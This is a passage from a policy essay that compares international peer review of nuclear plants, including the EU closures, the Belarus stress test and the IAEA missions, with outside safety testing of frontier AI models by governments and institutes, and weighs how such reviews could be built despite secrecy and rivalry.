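| Bohunice V1, Slovakia | 2 | End of 2006 and end of 2008 | €603m |
| Kozloduy, Bulgaria | 4 | End of 2002 and end of 2006 | €850m |

All eight reactors closed on time, though the countries did not close them willingly. Lithuania campaigned until 2009 to keep its second reactor running until 2012. In Bulgaria there were attempts to postpone the last closures, and later to reopen the reactors. EU membership was worth far more to these countries than a few reactors, and the aid made the loss easier to accept. The aid was less effective at getting the dismantling finished. The European Court of Auditors (2016) found that it had not created the right incentives for timely and cost-effective dismantling.

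The Bulgarian case most weakens the view that external review can settle such disputes. According to BTA's *Bulgaria Agrees to Decommission Kozloduy Units 3, 4* (2025), critics of the closures pointed to a 2002 IAEA evaluation that Kozloduy's third and fourth reactors could run safely for another eight or nine years. Bulgaria asked the EU to do a technical check and take the results into account, but both reactors still shut the day before the country joined. BTA cites an estimate that closing four reactors in all cost Bulgaria more than €8 billion, about ten times the planned aid.

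A favourable review was evidently not enough to keep the reactors open. The EU may have been right to demand their closure, since old designs have faults that good management cannot remove. But a host has less reason to invite reviewers if it expects the same demand whatever they find. The same would be true of an AI developer if officials restricted its model after a good test result.

### The stress test of Belarus's plant

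Belarus had not applied to join the EU, so its neighbours had much less to offer or withhold. It was building its first nuclear plant at Astravets, close to the Lithuanian capital, Vilnius. In June 2011 Belarus volunteered for a stress test, which EU countries were using to check whether their own plants could withstand an extreme earthquake, flood or loss of power.

The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), which brings together national regulators, organised the review. ENSREG received Belarus's own assessment in October 2017 and sent 17 experts to Belarus for five days the following March. It published their report in July 2018. The country then drew up an action plan, and in July 2020 a second team of reviewers sent 93 questions about it.

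The plant began producing electricity in November 2020, before the reviewers had finished. Lithuania stopped buying power from Belarus that month. In February 2021 the Lithuanian government complained that Belarus had not implemented 21 of the 29 recommendations and demanded that the plant stop operating until Belarus had dealt with all of them. According to the Lithuanian Ministry of Energy's *Commissioning and operation of Unit 1 of the Belarusian NPP* (2021), Belarusian officials maintained that the stress test had found no safety deficits. The plant started commercial operation that June. The European Commission (2021) called this regrettable but accepted that licensing was a matter for Belarus.

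The review still seems to have achieved something. By November 2021, Belarus had implemented 17 of ENSREG's 22 recommendations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *ENSREG sees significant progress at Belarus nuclear plant*. (Lithuania was counting from a longer list.) The European Commission promised to pursue the rest in *The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group peer review* (2021). Foreign pressure was enough to get reviewers into the plant and most of their advice adopted, although some of the changes might have happened anyway. Nobody outside Belarus could delay the start-up until the changes were made.

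### The failed attempt to make missions compulsory

Ministers met in Vienna three months after Fukushima to discuss what should change. An IAEA summary of the meeting records a suggestion that OSART and IRRS missions become mandatory for every country with nuclear plants in operation or under construction, and that the results be public. It also records the idea of a mechanism for selecting the plants, which would have taken that choice away from the host country.

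The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, wanted reviewers to visit 10% of the world's plants within three years. If that meant a tenth of the roughly 440 reactors then in operation, the target was about 15 reactors a year. OSART has averaged five or six missions a year, though one mission can cover several reactors, so the increase would have been large but not impossible.

The United States, India, China and Pakistan opposed any move towards compulsory outside inspection, according to Eco-Business' *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan*. They argued that national authorities are responsible for safety. That argument has some merit, because only a national regulator is there all year and can shut a plant. France, Germany, Switzerland and Canada were among the states that wanted stricter measures. The IAEA looked for a compromise, and by its third draft the plan put more emphasis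 on the proposals being voluntary (Ahram Online's *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened*).

The IAEA's board approved the post-Fukushima safety plan by consensus in September 2011, but the plan gave the agency no power to enforce safety. Diplomats quoted in Energy Daily's *Post Fukushima UN action plan approved* mainly blamed American pressure for weakening the text, and Switzerland called it a considerable step backwards. Canada told the closed meeting that people would see the plan as "a timid response", according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Agency’s Board Adopts Safety Plan* (2011).

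EU members went further among themselves. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2009/71/Euratom* (2009) already required each country, at least once every ten years, to assess its nuclear regulator and invite an international peer review of relevant parts of the system. In 2014 the members added two duties:

- At least every six years, all members must examine one safety topic at their plants, let the others review the results, act on the findings and publish reports.
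- After an accident that requires measures to protect the public outside the plant, the country must invite an international review without undue delay.

The first topical review ran from 2016 to 2018 and covered ageing reactors. Nineteen countries took part, and reviewers and members of the public submitted more than 2,300 questions, according to ENSREG's *Topical Peer Reviews*. The second, on fire protection, ended in 2025 and identified 54 areas for improvement in particular countries. A third should run from 2027 to 2031. Switzerland and Ukraine joined both completed reviews although EU law did not require them to.

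The EU could make reviews compulsory because its members had already accepted a common court and a Commission that can sue a government for breaking EU law. The four countries that resisted compulsory missions at the IAEA took no part in the EU's decision. The directive still leaves each government some choice over which parts of its regulatory system to open to the ten-yearly review, and it does not require an OSART mission to any plant.

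### From foreign governments to the developer

Lithuania could not order the managers of the Astravets nuclear plant to admit anyone, so it had to persuade the government of Belarus, which controlled the operator, either directly or through the EU. Foreign pressure generally reaches a nuclear plant through the home government, which invites the reviewers, and the national regulator, whose licence the operator needs. Several of these links are missing for AI.

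| Link | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Foreigners could be harmed | Fallout crosses borders | Cyberattacks and other misuse cross borders |
| Governments question one another about safety | Convention meetings every three years; EU reviews | No equivalent; the main network of testing institutes discusses methods |
| Reviewers share a standard | IAEA safety standards | A first joint guide to testing, but no agreed level of safety |
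| The home government can compel the company | The operator needs a licence | No US licence, though officials have held up releases |
| Foreign governments can act on the company directly | Rarely | The EU can fine a developer or restrict its model |

The first link, pressure from other states, is weaker for AI than for nuclear power. A dangerous reactor most threatens neighbouring countries, which gives them a strong reason to complain. An AI model can do damage almost anywhere, so the risk is spread across many countries and each has less reason to act. To take invented figures, suppose a developer's carelessness carries an expected cost to foreigners of $1 billion, and a serious diplomatic campaign costs $50 million. A single neighbour that bore the whole loss would campaign. If 100 countries shared it equally, each would stand to lose $10 million and none would campaign alone. The 27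 EU members together would stand to lose $270 million, more than the cost of a joint campaign. This suggests why foreign pressure on AI developers comes mainly from the EU rather than from individual governments.

### The network of AI testing institutes

AI's closest counterpart to the IAEA's safety work is a network that governments set up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the members then renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and concentrated on the science of testing.

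The network has held three joint tests. One tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested AI agents, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists every member except the United States among the participants. One group checked in nine languages whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist fraud. The better of the two models behaved safely in about 57% of cases in its best language, compared with up to 99% in an earlier exercise that used conversations. This comparison is rough because the tasks and models differed.

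The exercise revealed more about testing than about any developer. When the institutes used other AI models to grade the agents, the models' grades differed from those of human experts 23% to 28% of the time and were usually more lenient. In the cybersecurity tests, the agents ran into software bugs on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so some scores may have been too low. The institutes published the results without naming the models, which was reasonable for research into methods but meant that no company could gain or lose from the outcome.

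In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose tests, get the best performance out of a model and make results comparable, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This is useful groundwork, because nuclear reviewers could not do their job without common standards. But the guide doesn't set out what results are good enough, which an OSART team also needs to know.

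The US position is cautious. NIST (2026), the parent institute of CAISI, wrote in February that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" and for sound measurement in the network. Any government would do the same, but most of the companies that the other members would like to examine are based in the United States.

### Foreign testers and American models

Foreign governments test American models at the companies' invitation. In late 2024 the British and US institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and the British institute has since tested others, including GPT-5.5. When Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the British institute in September 2026, Britain had no treaty to cite and no review meeting where it could ask the US government about the decision.

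The US government can also block foreign reviewers. Its June 2026 order against Anthropic covered every foreign national, which on its face would include the staff of an allied government's testing institute. Foreign reviewers of a nuclear plant need an invitation from the plant's home government, and the operator usually then cooperates, whereas foreign reviewers of a leading American model need the company's consent and may still lose access if the US government objects.

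The EU avoids this problem by regulating developers directly, and the US government has objected. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned European leaders against tightening their rules on American technology companies. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In December, the US trade representative named European companies that might face restrictions in return, including the AI developer Mistral. These complaints mostly concerned digital taxes, competition and online content, and only partly AI safety, but the threat of retaliation extends to all EU enforcement against American firms.

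A US tariff increase could easily outweigh an AI Act fine. The EU sold the United States about €530 billion of goods in 2024, so one extra percentage point of tariff on the same trade would be about €5 billion a year. That is more than three times the maximum fine for a company with $50 billion of turnover. American objections have not stopped enforcement, and the Commission began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. But they do mean that a developer's home government may protect it from foreign pressure instead of passing that pressure on.

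### Chinese developers

Unlike the United States, China has required companies since August 2023 to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many generative AI services to the Chinese public. The checks focus heavily on political content and involve no foreign reviewers. China also does not belong to the testing network.

Foreigners can test many Chinese models without permission because developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for example, released an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025. Such tests are not external safety reviews, because the testers have no more access than the public. They also come after release, when the developer can no longer recall the weights.

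The Chinese government accepts foreign scrutiny in other fields. The IRRS team that reviewed its nuclear regulator in mid-2025 included American, Russian and European experts, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China’s nuclear safety framework*. They discussed an unflattering subject, the shortage of trained staff for China's growing number of reactors.

### The AI incentives beside the nuclear one

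| Source of pressure | Who presses | What a refuser loses | Who is covered | Who sets the scope | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear missions** | Other governments, through the home government | Neighbours' trust; an EU member that refuses a required review breaks the law | Plants and regulators in countries that ask; all EU members | The IAEA and the host; EU members jointly for topical reviews | Plants on request; EU regulators every 10 years; EU topics every 6 |
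| US federal testing | White House and CAISSI | Possibly a prompt launch | Five companies with agreements | Government agencies | Around releases |
| White House Accord | White House task force | Official goodwill; no stated penalty | Six signatories | Mostly the company | No date for repeating an audit |
| Illinois law | Attorney general | Up to $1m, then up to $3m per violation | Large frontier developers | The law and the company's own framework | Yearly from 2028 |
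| EU Code of Practice | AI Office | Simpler compliance; fines for obstructing the office | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The Code names the risks; developer and evaluator agree the tests | Major releases, with exemptions |
| Legal protection in California | Courts and injured people | Evidence of care in a lawsuit | Developers that volunteer | Reviewers the state designates | No schedule |
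| Government purchasing | Agencies that buy AI | Contracts, if agencies made review a condition | Suppliers | The buyer | Set by contract |
| Insurance | Insurers | Cover or a lower premium | Mostly companies that use AI | The insurer | Quarterly for AIUC-1 |
| Investors | Funders and shareholders | Capital or votes | Companies that need either | Whoever drafts the condition | No regular safety audits so far |
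| Reputation | Customers, staff and raters | Trust and sales | Well-known developers | Mostly the developer | Around releases |

Nuclear missions are fairly infrequent. An Illinois auditor will come ten times as often as the EU requires an international team to visit a nuclear regulator. The advantage of the missions is that they don't depend on one country's politics. If a government loses interest in nuclear safety, its neighbours will keep asking questions. By contrast, US federal AI testing changed character within a few months when the White House wanted it to.

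### How AI could build the missing links

Governments accepted nuclear missions despite their rivalries because each benefited when the others ran their plants safely. The first OSART team went to South Korea in 1983, during the Cold War, and by 2022 Russia had hosted 12 missions and China 13. Governments have a similar interest in stopping one another's AI models from breaking into foreign computers.

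The easiest place to start would be an international review of national testing institutes. An AI version of IRRS could send experts from several countries to examine whether an institute has enough staff, whether it publishes its findings, and whether the officials who supervise its tests also negotiate releases. Such a team would have had plenty to examine at CAISSI in 2026. It would need no model weights and few company secrets, so a government that refused a review could not blame the developers' need for secrecy.

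Governments could also copy the Convention's written questions. Only a few countries host frontier developers, so their meeting could be much smaller than the one in Vienna. Each government would report on incidents and outside reviews at its companies, and the others would ask about the gaps. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many testing incidents they had had. A regular meeting would let countries with less power than the EU put such questions to the US government and expect an answer.

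Foreign governments also have more leverage over AI developers than over nuclear operators, because the developers depend more on foreign customers. Belarus could run its nuclear plant without selling electricity to Lithuania, but the leading American AI developers earn revenue worldwide. If several countries with mid-sized markets asked for the same safety review, developers would find it hard to ignore them, and would prefer one review that satisfied them all to a separate one for each.

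### How secrecy and rivalry could stop it

A visitor with enough access to an AI company might help a competitor or a foreign government copy its best model or the methods behind it. Nuclear reviews carry less of this risk, because learning how a plant maintains its pumps does not let a visitor take the reactor. OSART teams spend most of their time watching people work, which is what a frontier developer would least like a foreign official to do. Reading rooms and supervised testing would reduce the danger, but they will not satisfy a government that suspects the visitors of spying.

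AI is also harder than nuclear technology to divide into civil and military parts. The Convention on Nuclear Safety covers civil power plants on land but not weapons or submarines. The National Security Agency was using Mythos while Anthropic was selling it to companies, so a foreign review of the commercial product could reveal what an intelligence service can do. The US government would probably refuse a review for that reason alone, and China would have the same concern about its own models.

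Nuclear missions are also too slow for reviewing AI models. A developer that releases a major model every 110 days or so, on average, would release five or six between the government's letter and the reviewers' arrival, and about five more before the follow-up visit. The delay matters less for a review of how a company makes decisions or how a regulator works, because these change more slowly.

The objections are therefore strong against foreign inspection of models but fairly weak against reviews of testing institutes or governments questioning each other. These milder measures could make it more embarrassing for a government to leave its own testers without access, staff or the right to publish, though they would not give outsiders access to a developer.

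Governments might go further after a serious accident. OSART followed Three Mile Island within about three years, the Convention came into force ten years after Chernobyl, and the EU added its compulsory topical and post-accident reviews three years after Fukushima. But even after Fukushima, the United States and China, home to nearly all the leading AI developers, did not accept compulsory missions to their nuclear plants.
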